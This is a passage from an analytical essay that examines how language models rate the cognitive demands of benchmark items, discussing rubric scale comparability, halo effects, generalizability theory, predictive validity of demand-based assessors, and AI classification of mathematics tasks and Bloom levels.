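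Prunty and colleagues dropped two scales for poor agreement, then merged 12 of the remaining 16 into four broader ones because their levels tended to rise and fall together. For example, theory of mind and emotion became social cognition. Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, and perception and pattern recognition became one scale for integrating and controlling information. The other four scales stayed separate, leaving eight in total.

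They explain that demanding items often need many abilities at once. Another possible cause is that the annotators gave high levels on several scales to any question that looked hard. In either case, their statistical model could not separate all 18 demands on these items, even though each demand had its own rubric.

#### Are the eight scales comparable?

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Prunty and colleagues define levels only within each capability. A 4 for working memory and a 4 for theory of mind both mean a high demand, but not necessarily an equally high one. Treating levels as comparable across capabilities would be hard to defend, but their later steps partly depend on it. They compute each merged scale by averaging the levels on its original scales, which makes sense only if those levels are roughly comparable.

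Their model also treats one level as the same increase in difficulty on every scale. On scale $k$, a system's margin on item $j$ is

$$m_{jk} = c_k - D_{jk}$$

where $c_k$ is the system's capability and $D_{jk}$ is the item's level. A scale that an item does not need, where the level is 0, contributes nothing. The model combines the other margins into a chance of success, giving more weight to the smallest.

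If we rewrote a rubric so that every item that needed the capability moved up one level, raising $c_k$ by 1 would leave every margin unchanged. The system would then look one level more capable, even though its answers would be the same.

This matters for Prunty and colleagues' main result about AI systems, which is that the six they tested, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles with very similar shapes. The average capability was 5.6 for semantic memory and 0.3 for object permanence, which is knowing that things still exist when out of sight. The systems may really share these strengths and weaknesses, but uneven rubrics would also produce similar shapes, because they would raise or lower the same scales for every system. A one-level shift could change the order of social cognition (4.1), language (4.0) and information integration and control (3.7), though it could not explain the whole gap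 between semantic memory and object permanence.

Prunty and colleagues checked their method on 20 simulated agents whose capabilities they knew. They generated each agent's answers from the annotated levels, then tried to recover its capabilities from the answers. The correlation between true and recovered values averaged 0.84 across the eight scales. This tests the statistics but not the rubrics, because the simulated agents succeed or fail according to the annotated levels, even where those levels are badly wrong. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise does not show whether real systems behave as their model assumes.

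### Scales on which more is not better

Capability scales rest on the assumption that more ability never hurts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends rubric annotation to propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. Both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. The paper's four scales run from −3 to +3 and cover a preference for red over blue, attitude to risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

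A single level is not enough here, so GPT-4.1 gives each item an interval. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. Even a slight preference for red could lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a stronger preference for red and still choose correctly, so the interval is wider. Apart from a scaling factor, the chance of success is the product of two logistic curves,

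$$P \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's propensity and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the interval. If there is no upper limit, the second factor becomes 1, which leaves the usual curve for a capability.

The rubric also has to treat zero differently for propensities, because 0 on a propensity scale means a neutral tendency rather than no demand. An item that requires neutrality is different from one that the propensity doesn't affect.

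Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added three of the propensity ratings to the 18 DeLeAn levels for items from six of the ADeLe benchmarks. When assessors were tested on a benchmark left out of their training data, the extra ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average across 12 models. On new items from the benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. So the intervals contain some information about success, but better predictions do not show that GPT-4.1 puts the ends of the intervals in the right places.

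### The range of the scale and favourite numbers

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, rated the same 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. They judged, for example, how similar two sentences are or how good a summary is. The table shows how closely the average human and average model ratings agreed, measured by intraclass correlation.

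| Scale | All six models | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.816 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.760 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.810 |

This is mildly encouraging for DeLeAn, which also runs from 0 to 5. But the differences between 0–5 and 0–100 are too small to mean much with 150 items, and the 0–10 scale did best on one benchmark of open-ended conversations. Raters could also use fractions, such as 3.5, so the experiment varied the range of the scale and not how many levels it had. We therefore can't conclude from it whether six levels are better than four or eight.

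How much each model's ratings changed with the scale may be more relevant. After Li and colleagues converted all the ratings to a common range, each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for judging whether a text was toxic, but only 0.74 for the open-ended conversations. The range seems to matter more where the criteria are vaguer. Some DeLeAn scales, such as critical thinking, leave more to the rater's judgement than others, so changing the range might affect them most.

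Models may also favour certain numbers. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Licht and colleagues, who found that when models rate texts on numerical scales, their ratings tend to cluster on a few values and avoid the extremes. Different models produced different distributions of ratings for the same texts.

Hong and colleagues' own experiment shows that such ratings can be very repeatable but inaccurate. They had GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and estimate the 0–10 rating each fan had given the experience. Between repeated runs, 87% of the estimates were identical, but only 36% matched the fan's rating, and the estimates were about one point too low on average. They were too high for fans who gave 0–2 and too low for those who gave 7–8. The model may have avoided extreme numbers, and fans who enjoyed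 the day may also have written mostly about what went wrong. Hong and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

Describing every level should reduce raters' tendency to favour certain numbers, because it gives them a reason to choose 4 over 3, but it does not guarantee an even spread. In Prunty and colleagues' final battery, 97% of items are at level 1 or 2 for language, and no item reaches level 5 on any of the eight scales. They attribute the lack of high levels to the benchmarks. Their averaging may also have contributed, because they average two models' ratings on up to four original scales, and an item reaches level 5 only if that mean is at least 4.5.

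### Wording, order and separate prompts

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) count two versions of a rubric as the same only if they differ very slightly. To test whether a model grades consistently, they add typing errors, insert line breaks or replace some words with synonyms. They regard a rubric with reordered items as a new measuring instrument that researchers should test separately, because earlier studies found that such changes can alter a model's output substantially.

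By contrast, Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, holds that the ratings should not depend on the order of a rubric's descriptors, the role the prompt gives the model, or the format of the model's reply. On this view, if listing the levels from 5 down to 0 changes the ratings, the change is measurement error.

Kishore's view suits demand levels better. The DeLeAn rubrics define level 3 by its description and examples, which are the same whether the rater reads level 3 before or after level 4. Calling the reversed rubric a new instrument would not help someone who had used it and wanted to compare the results with ADeLe's. Changing the examples is a harder case, because two sets of examples may illustrate a level equally well, but they also help to define it.

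Using a separate prompt for each scale could also affect the levels. Rating each question on all 18 scales at once would cut the number of prompts for the battery from 289,944 to 16,108, but it risks a halo effect, in which a high rating on one scale raises the next. Separate prompts keep earlier ratings out of the model's context, although the model may still rate hard-looking questions highly on every scale. The comparison of rival scales does not isolate the effect of this choice. Researchers could measure it by having a model rate a few hundred items both ways and checking whether the scales correlate more strongly when they share a prompt.

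### Separating the sources of variation

Studies of rating reliability often change one thing at a time, such as the model or the order of the answer options. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the effects of several changes together. Kishore's tutorial explains how to apply it to language models, using an example in which they rate how appropriately English learners write a request to a professor. The tutorial's data are all simulated, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model.

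In the simulation, three models rate 120 requests on a scale from 0 to 5, using four versions of the same prompt and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The method divides the variance of the ratings among its possible sources. The table gives Kishore's simulated values and what each source would mean for demand levels.

| Source | Variance | Meaning for demand levels |
|---|---|---|
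| Items | 1.089 | Some items are more demanding than others |
| Versions | 0.053 | One rubric version gives higher levels overall |
| Models | 0.077 | One model gives higher levels overall |
| Items × versions | 0.052 | Rubric versions rank the items differently |
| Items × models | 0.154 | Models rank the items differently |
| Versions × models | 0.009 | A version raises one model's levels more than another's |
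| Items × versions × models | 0.072 | A version changes how a particular model ranks the items |
| Runs and other error | 0.108 | Levels change when nothing else does |

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences between items, leaving out anything that shifts all the ratings equally. For one model, one version and one run, it is

$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.74$$

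This coefficient is suitable if we only want to rank items. If we use the level itself, for example to say that a model's ability is 4.3, the overall shifts between versions and models also count as error. Adding those three variances to the denominator gives the dependability coefficient, which is 0.67. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed very closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, so a researcher who checked only repeat runs would have been far too confident in the levels.

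Averaging ratings over several conditions reduces the error. Averaging five runs of one model and version raises the generalizability coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, because runs were a small source of error. Averaging four ratings, from two models with two versions each, raises it to 0.88. The best mix for a fixed number of ratings depends on the variances, so it might be different for real demand ratings.

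The published comparison of GPT-4o and Gemini on questions about time suggests that roughly two-thirds of the error on DeLeAn's everyday knowledge scale comes from differences in the models' overall severity. The average difference of 1.59 levels gives a variance between models of about $1.59^2/2$, or 1.3. Half the remaining mean squared gap of 1.4 gives a further 0.7 for disagreements about particular items and random error. The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only two models.

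A fuller study could have four models rate 300 items with six versions of each rubric and two runs of every combination. That makes 14,400 ratings per scale and 259,200 for all 18, slightly fewer than in the ADeLe battery. The six versions could combine three sets of anchors with two orders, from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 0, to separate the effect of the examples from that of their order. For each scale, the items could include the 50 that people have already rated. The rest should be a random sample of the battery, since extra items at rare levels would make the ratings look more dependable.

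The human ratings would be essential, because generalizability theory treats any bias that all the models share as a real difference between items. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making the models, but not the people, rate longer answers higher. The coefficients did not reveal the bias, which appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the models' and people's ratings with answer length. Demand ratings could have the same problem if models overestimate how much reasoning long questions need.

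Four models would also be too few to estimate precisely how much models differ in general. In Kishore's simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between models runs from 0.02 to 4.1 when there are three models. Researchers could limit their conclusions to the models they used, or use more models.

Writing the rubrics would probably take more human effort than collecting the ratings. With three anchors at each of six levels, two new sets for all 18 scales would need 648 examples, and experts would have to check that each one belonged at its level. A sensible first study would cover only a few scales, such as everyday knowledge, where the levels have been least stable, and logical reasoning, where even LLaMA-3.1-8B agreed closely with people.

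## Do the scales measure what they are named after?

GPT-4o rated every item on 18 scales, but the scales may not measure 18 different things. If GPT-4o gave any question that looked hard a high level on every scale, the ratings would mostly repeat one judgement of difficulty. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) argues that any framework with several dimensions needs discriminant validity, its term for evidence that the dimensions do not overlap in this way.

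Zhou and colleagues looked for overlap between scales by correlating the levels on every pair across the whole battery. Most of the 153 pairs have low or moderate correlations, and only two are above 0.8. Both involve the conceptualisation, learning and abstraction scale, which correlates strongly with the metacognition scales and with logical reasoning. Everyday knowledge and social sciences have several negative correlations, especially with quantitative and logical reasoning, which makes sense because a question about a film director's life rarely needs much mathematics.

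These figures depend on which questions the benchmarks contain. If people who write hard logic problems tend to write ones that also need new concepts, the two demands will rise together even though they are different. Zhou and colleagues therefore call two scales redundant only if nobody could construct an item that is high on one and low on the other. A low correlation shows that such items exist, and at a correlation of 0.8 they are rare but still possible. For example, applying a known formula can take several steps without requiring a new concept, as in the medical calculation described earlier, which GPT-4o rated 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for conceptualisation.

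The test is easy to pass, however. A single item is enough, and because GPT-4o supplies both levels, the item may only look distinctive because one of them is wrong. Random errors also make scales look more distinct than they are. If the errors on two scales are unrelated, then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scales. Two scales that measured exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, would have a correlation of only 0.8. A correlation just above that could therefore mean almost complete overlap.

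*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports similar correlations, from 0.45 to 0.74, among five criteria for grading 210 attempts at consulting tasks, but concludes that the criteria probably reflect only two or three underlying factors. Zhou and colleagues could accept the same conclusion about their own battery and still maintain that the scales differ in principle. But anyone using the published levels needs the scales to differ on the items in the battery.

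### Does one impression leak into every scale?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character correlated more strongly than was plausible. Language models that grade answers may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has them judge one criterion at a time to avoid it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that the more dimensions a rubric lists, the more they can interfere with one another.

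Zhou and colleagues used a separate prompt for every scale, which should reduce the halo effect but probably doesn't eliminate it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian students' essays on five competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so some correlation between the scores is genuine. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, grader severity and competency difficulty, and measured the remaining correlation. The median correlation was 0.31 when six of the cheaper models scored all five competencies in one reply, and 0.16 when they scored each competency in a separate call. Separate calls reduced the halo effect for five of the six models.

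A halo effect alone cannot explain the DeLeAn ratings, because then none of the correlations would be negative and the medical item's levels would not range from 0 to 5. But GPT-4o may rate correctly whether an item needs a capability at all, which is often obvious, while a general impression of the item influences its choice between 2, 3 and 4. The zeros would then be correct, but the higher levels would be too similar across scales. Correlations across the whole battery combine these two decisions. Recalculating them using only items above 0 on both scales would show whether the levels still differ when both demands are present.

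Zhou and colleagues report that the scales for volume and atypicality both correlate highly with other demands. This gives some reason for concern, because the two scales are supposed to capture what makes an item harder without changing the thinking it requires. Long, unusual questions may need more reasoning, or GPT-4o may rate them as if they did.

One way to separate these explanations is to take the two scales from different raters. Suppose GPT-4o's levels for logical reasoning and conceptualisation correlate at 0.8, and we replace its conceptualisation levels with those from an equally accurate model. If the correlation stays at 0.8, the overlap does not come from GPT-4o's own impressions. If it falls to 0.6, a general impression peculiar to GPT-4o probably explains the difference. Abbood and colleagues already have ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini on all 18 scales for questions about time,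 so they could make this comparison without collecting new ratings.

But an impression that both models shared would go undetected. To find it, researchers could write pairs of items that differ in only one demand. Zhou and colleagues' example of one addition and ten additions is already such a pair, since volume should rise and quantitative reasoning should stay the same. Replacing a famous treaty with an obscure one in a history question should raise the level for social sciences but not for logical reasoning. If the other levels rose too, the rater would be basing them on something other than the demands they are meant to measure.

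The existing human ratings cannot answer the question, because people rated each sampled item on only one scale. Having the same people rate items on all 18 scales would not be enough, because a rater's overall impression of an item can influence their ratings on several scales, which is called halo. When Sunkavalli compared models with trained graders on two sets of American essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human graders. It would be better to assign different people to different scales, so that each person's impression could affect only one.

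### How well do the levels predict success?

Besides agreement with people, Zhou and colleagues' main argument for the levels is that they predict which items a model will answer correctly. To make these predictions, they train an assessor for each subject model on the 18 levels and unguessability of items that the model has already attempted.

In the easiest of their three tests, they split the items into ten parts and predicted each part after training the assessor on the other nine, so it had seen other items from the same tasks. In the two harder tests, they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of training.

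They also built two assessors that use the question's text instead of demand levels. One averages the GloVe embeddings of the question's words, which are lists of numbers that encode how words are used, and feeds the average to a random forest. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success directly from the question. The table shows the mean AUROC.

| Input to the assessor | Further items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
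|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The figures for the two text-based assessors come from the 2025 preprint. The preprint's figures for the demand levels are within 0.001 of those shown here. Its tables confirm that the two captions in the *Nature* supplement are swapped and that 0.747 is the result for new benchmarks.

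On new questions from the same tasks, the fine-tuned model predicts as well as the demand levels do. Training it takes 300 hours on one graphics processor for each subject model, while the random forest trains in four seconds on a laptop once the questions have been assigned levels. The levels have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. When the forest uses embeddings instead, it does slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it has learned to associate certain words with success in its training benchmarks, and the same words mean something different elsewhere.

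The demand-based assessors also predict probabilities closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average difference is 0.037, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. But both text-based assessors are fairly weak baselines. GloVe dates from 2014, and averaging its embeddings discards word order. LLaMA-3.1-8B is much weaker than GPT-4o, which produced the demand levels. A larger fine-tuned model might narrow the gap.

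All these results are about 15 particular models. The newest, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, date from late 2024 and early 2025. Overall success rates across the 15 ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an older OpenAI model, to 84% for o1. Current models are far more capable and would presumably fail far fewer of these items. The averages also give more weight to the more accurate models, which raises the first figure from about 0.825 to 0.838.

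The six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and are the most like today's models, were the hardest to predict on new benchmarks. AUROC was 0.08 to 0.14 lower for them on new benchmarks than on further items from familiar tasks, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 lower for the other nine models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few items hard enough to challenge the strongest models, in which case adding harder items would help. Reasoning models may also fail for reasons the 18 scales do not cover, such as abandoning a long calculation or misreading the required format, in which case new scales would help.

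### Which scales do the predicting?

Zhou and colleagues repeated the three tests with fewer or broader inputs. The extraneous dimensions in the table are atypicality, volume and unguessability.

| Inputs | Further items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except the extraneous dimensions | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
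| Six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Extraneous dimensions only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

An assessor given only the three extraneous dimensions achieves about 70% of the full assessor's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that familiarity, length and answer format explain much of models' success on current benchmarks, and that the benchmarks therefore don't purely measure what they are claimed to measure. However, an assessor given only the other 16 inputs achieves about 97% of the improvement. The two sets must contain much of the same information, which fits the high correlations of volume and atypicality with other scales. Volume may predict failure partly because long questions also tend to need more reasoning.

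The 11 broader dimensions combine related scales by taking the highest level among them. The five knowledge scales become one, so a question that needs undergraduate law has the same knowledge level as one that needs undergraduate chemistry. Using the broader dimensions lowers predictive performance on new benchmarks by only 0.002. Distinguishing kinds of knowledge therefore adds very little to prediction, though it may still help explain a failure.

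The six most important inputs are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Zhou and colleagues chose these six using assessors trained on the whole battery, including the benchmarks they later held out, so the figures for the six may be slightly too high. When they added inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, predictions for new tasks and benchmarks stopped improving after about eight inputs.

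To measure the importance of an input, they shuffled its values among the items and recorded how much worse the predictions became. This understates the importance of scales that overlap, because the assessor can get similar information from another scale. Unguessability overlaps little with the other scales, which partly explains its high rank. It also affects success directly, since a model that doesn't know the answer can sometimes guess it. And it helps identify which benchmark an item comes from, since questions with ten options, for example, are typical of MMLU-Pro.

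The high rank of calibrating knowns and unknowns is harder to explain. The scale was the most important input for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and the third most important for Meta's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the importance of this scale and of unguessability to the many multiple-choice questions in 2024 benchmarks. But many open questions also require a model to judge what it is sure of, just as choosing among ten plausible options does.

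GPT-4o may instead be using the scale to rate overall difficulty. To rate an ordinary question, it has to estimate how uncertain a respondent would be, and people are usually more uncertain about harder questions. Ratings of overall difficulty would predict failure well.

Zhou and colleagues could check this with data they already have, by correlating the levels on this scale with GPT-4o's answers when they simply asked it how difficult each item was. A stronger test would be to ask the subject models how confident they are in each answer. If the scale measures what it is named after, the models' confidence should distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well at higher levels, even among items they get right equally often. If higher levels only bring more wrong answers, the scale measures difficulty.

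### Why accurate predictions don't confirm the names

A random forest does not use the names of its inputs, so its predictions would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "logical reasoning" and "verbal comprehension" throughout the data. Any explanation that mentioned either capability would then be wrong.

If GPT-4o put biology questions, such as the one about fertilisation, on the applied sciences scale but gave them the right level, an assessor that uses only the highest knowledge level would not be affected. That assessor predicts almost as well as the full one, so such errors could be common without much effect on AUROC.

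Even 18 versions of the same difficulty rating could give good predictions. On familiar tasks, GPT-4o's answer to the bare question about difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.729. Suppose these ratings follow a normal distribution and half of their variance among items with the same outcome is random error. Averaging 18 of them with independent errors would then raise the AUROC to about 0.80. On new benchmarks, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.699 to about 0.76, slightly above the 0.747 for the DeLeAn levels.

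The figure of one half is only an assumption. Repeated ratings from one model would probably share many of their errors, so the real gain might be much smaller. Researchers could measure the gain by asking GPT-4o, in 18 different wordings, how difficult each item is and training assessors on the answers. If these assessors predicted as well as the ones that use DeLeAn, the predictive results would not be evidence that the 18 scales measure different things.

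Zhou and colleagues also examined each scale separately, using only the items on which no other scale has a higher level. Success tended to fall as the level rose on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning, and 14 of the correlations had a magnitude above 0.25. The weakest were for spatio-physical reasoning, social sciences, mind modelling and everyday knowledge. They attribute the weak correlations to the small part these demands play in the benchmarks.

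This is better than looking at all the items together, but it does not isolate a capability. On the selected items, the level on the chosen scale is also the item's highest level on any scale, so the correlation may partly reflect general difficulty. Items can also tie for their highest level. An item whose highest level is 4, shared by logical reasoning, conceptualisation and critical thinking, counts towards all three results. The ability estimates use the same selection, so failing that item lowers all three estimates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates therefore depend on how the demands correlate in the battery.

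#### Differences between models

Comparing models that should have different strengths gives better evidence that the scales measure what they are named after. Zhou and colleagues found that ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, even when they were small models distilled from a larger one (trained on its outputs). A small model has less room to store facts, but it can learn to work through a problem in steps. We would therefore expect this pattern if the scales measure knowledge and reasoning, and a single scale of difficulty could not produce it.

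The comparison supports a broad division between knowledge and reasoning, but not every scale within those groups. Zhou and colleagues were surprised to find that reasoning models also did much better on mind modelling. They suggest that thinking step by step may help a model separate the facts of a situation from what the people in it believe. They also warn that the result rests on only about 300 items.

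One of the battery's items suggests another explanation. A celebrity is the subject of gossip. If she says nothing, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster and wider. The solver must choose which of four statements has to be true. One is that she cannot stop the gossip from damaging her reputation. People and GPT-4o both rated this item 5 for mind modelling. But the solver is told how the public will react and mainly has to notice that both choices end badly, which is a short deduction that requires little insight into anyone's mind.

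GPT-4o answered the question correctly. Zhou and colleagues call it strange when a model succeeds on an item that both it and people rated extremely demanding. They suggest that either both ratings are wrong or the outcome depended on something the scales leave out. If both are wrong here, and many of the 300 or so items resemble this one, the reasoning models' advantage in mind modelling may be an advantage in logic.

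### Predicting success with a formula

A random forest can find any pattern that helps it predict, including one that has nothing to do with abilities. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that uses the scales in the way their names imply, by comparing an item's demand on each scale with the model's ability on the same scale. For ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$, it first calculates

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}$$

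which is the curve from item response theory with its slope set to 1. It then combines the values from $n$ scales into a single estimate:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The parameter $r$ controls how much a weak ability matters. With $r = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $r$ approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which low values affect more strongly. With a very large negative $r$, it gives almost the lowest value. The full formula also has a term for unguessability, which the following example leaves out.

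In the introduction to the preprint, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low. The formula gives these values:

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Ability minus demand | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
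| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The geometric mean is

$$(0.73 \times 0.12 \times 0.95 \times 0.88)^{1/4} \approx 0.52$$

so the formula gives the system a slightly better than even chance, although one ability is two levels short. The ordinary average is 0.67. Only the lowest value, 0.12, fits the prediction of failure.

The geometric mean is too high because strengths on the other scales make up for the weakness, and they make up for more of it when there are more scales. If a system's ability is two levels below the demand on one of 18 scales and four levels above it on the other 17, the geometric mean is 0.87. A chemistry question that needs no spatial reasoning, mind modelling or everyday knowledge would look easier for a system that was good at all three.

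A scale with a demand of 0 can also lower the estimate, as the first scale in the example does because the system's ability there is only 1, even though the item doesn't need that capability. Leaving out both scales with a demand of 0 would reduce the example's geometric mean to 0.34. In Prunty and colleagues' model, such scales have no effect.

Zhou and colleagues tested the full formula on the 15 subject models with three values of $r$:

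| Combination | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ($r = 0$) | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| $r = 0.25$ | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| Ordinary average ($r = 1$) | 0.741 | 0.137 |

These results are respectable for a formula with no training beyond the ability estimates. AUROC measures only how well the formula ranks items, and it can rank them fairly well even when its probabilities are unrealistic. The random forest's 0.838 shows that the levels contain much information the formula does not use.

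The formula assumes that a model's abilities limit its performance, so its results could show whether the scales work as intended. If an item really needs every capability on which it is rated highly, a serious shortfall on any one of them should usually cause failure, and combinations that emphasise the weakest ability should predict best. But the geometric mean, which emphasises the weakest ability more than $r = 0.25$ does, predicted less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the geometric mean may concentrate too much on one or a few shortfalls.

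A single shortfall might matter less than expected for at least two reasons. Models may compensate, for example by using knowledge of similar problems when their reasoning is weak. Or the shortfall may not be real, because the item is rated too high on that scale. A system that is good at logic and poor at mind modelling could probably answer the celebrity question, even though the question would seem to exceed its abilities.

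The way the formula handles guessing makes the comparison hard to interpret. Its extra term is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0 for a fully open question. A geometric mean is 0 whenever any of its values is 0, so the formula taken literally predicts certain failure on every such question, however able the system is. With $r = 0.25$ instead, the prediction for an open question cannot exceed 0.81. The geometric mean's poorer results may therefore come from this term and not from its emphasis on weak abilities.

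A cleaner test would remove unguessability from the average and use it to set a minimum chance of success, as item response theory often does for multiple-choice questions. It would also leave out scales with a demand of 0 and try negative values of $r$. If these changes made the lowest value the best predictor, the levels would look much more like separate requirements that a model has to meet. If an average still predicted better, researchers could take the items where a model succeeded despite a large shortfall in some capability and have people check whether those items needed it.

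## Do the levels match expert classifications and human results?

Teachers and examination boards classify questions by the thinking they require, and boards also know how many students answered each question correctly. Researchers can use these classifications and results to test a model's judgement without relying on AI benchmarks. The evidence comes from rating schemes other than DeLeAn, so it shows what mistakes to expect from models but not how accurate DeLeAn's published levels are.

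### Classifying mathematics tasks

The Task Analysis Guide, which Stein and Smith published in 1998, has four levels of cognitive demand. Teachers treat the first two as low demand and the last two as high.

- **Memorization** means reproducing a fact, rule or definition, such as naming the slope of $y = 8x + 15$.
- **Procedures without connections** means applying a known method without having to understand it, such as using cross products to solve $4/96 = x/6000$.
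- **Procedures with connections** means using a method in a way that depends on the ideas behind it, such as finding the decimal and percentage equivalents of a fraction on a ten-by-ten grid.
- **Doing mathematics** means working without a rehearsed path. In one task, a shop charges $15 to set up a T-shirt design and $8 per shirt, and the student has to write an equation for the price and explain it.

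In *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI tools on 12 tasks that experts had already classified, three at each of the four levels. Six of the tools were general-purpose, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and five were made for education, such as Khanmigo. For each task, the researchers uploaded the guide and the task, then asked the tool whether the demand was high or low and to explain its reasoning in detail. The tools also placed each task at one of the four levels.

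The tools matched the experts' level 62% of the time. DeepSeek did best at 83%, while ChatGPT, Claude and Khanmigo each matched it 50% of the time. As a group, the education products did no better than the general ones. The table shows totals from the published classifications.

| Experts' level | Tools: memorization | Without connections | With connections | Doing mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
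| Memorization | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Procedures without connections | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedures with connections | 0 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| Doing mathematics | 0 | 0 | 24 | 9 |

In 48 of the 50 errors, the tools were off by one level. In 42 of the 50, they moved a task at one end of the scale towards the middle. Errors at the ends can only go in that direction, but this doesn't explain why they were five times as common there as elsewhere. A similar bias on the DeLeAn scales would make the ratings of the most demanding questions too low, and would understate the ability of a model that can answer them.

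The 62% figure probably understates the tools' performance, though, because the prompt asked only for high or low, and the tools got that distinction right 95% of the time. Weighted kappa for the four levels is about 0.76, not far below the 0.81 between GPT-4o and the human consensus on critical thinking.

Fox and colleagues closely read the six replies that confused high demand with low and concluded that the tools gave too much weight to surface features, such as an explicit mention of a procedure. Two of their tasks test this more directly because they use the same story about defective light bulbs. One includes an instruction to set up a proportion, and the other leaves the method to students. The experts rated the open version one level more demanding. Five tools also rated it higher, six rated the two versions the same, and none rated it lower. Three tools rated the version with the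 instruction one level too low. The instruction is legitimate evidence, since one of the guide's questions is whether a task specifies the procedure, but those three tools seem to have given it more weight than everything else.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the experts' labels. Only DeepSeek classified the T-shirt task as doing mathematics. The experts put a companion task one level lower, although it gives a table of prices instead of the two charges, so students have to work out the $15 and the $8 themselves. No tool rated the T-shirt task above its companion, and many teachers might not either. Fox and colleagues did not measure how far experts agree with one another, so we cannot tell whether the labels are wrong.

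Another task asks for the decimal and percentage equivalents of ½ and ¼. The experts classify it as memorization, but seven tools classified it as a procedure. The right level depends on whether the student already knows these equivalents by heart, which can't be determined from the text of the task. ChatGPT didn't receive the two fractions, because they were lost when it read the file. The fractions matter, since the experts classify the same request about 3/8 as a procedure, but ChatGPT replied that their absence made no difference to the analysis.

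### Bloom's taxonomy

There is much more data on Bloom's taxonomy. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign one of six Bloom levels to each of 4,179 questions from five collections. They measured its performance by weighted F1, which combines, for each level, the share of that level's questions GPT-5 labeled correctly and the share of GPT-5's assignments to that level that were correct. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 0.71 to 0.76. With a list of typical verbs for each level and examples selected by two experienced teachers, it scored 0.76 to 0.84.

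Part of that gain may be artificial. The examples came from the collection being tested, and GPT-5 apparently classified every question in it. If so, the prompt could have contained the answers to as many as 60 of the 126 questions in the smallest collection.

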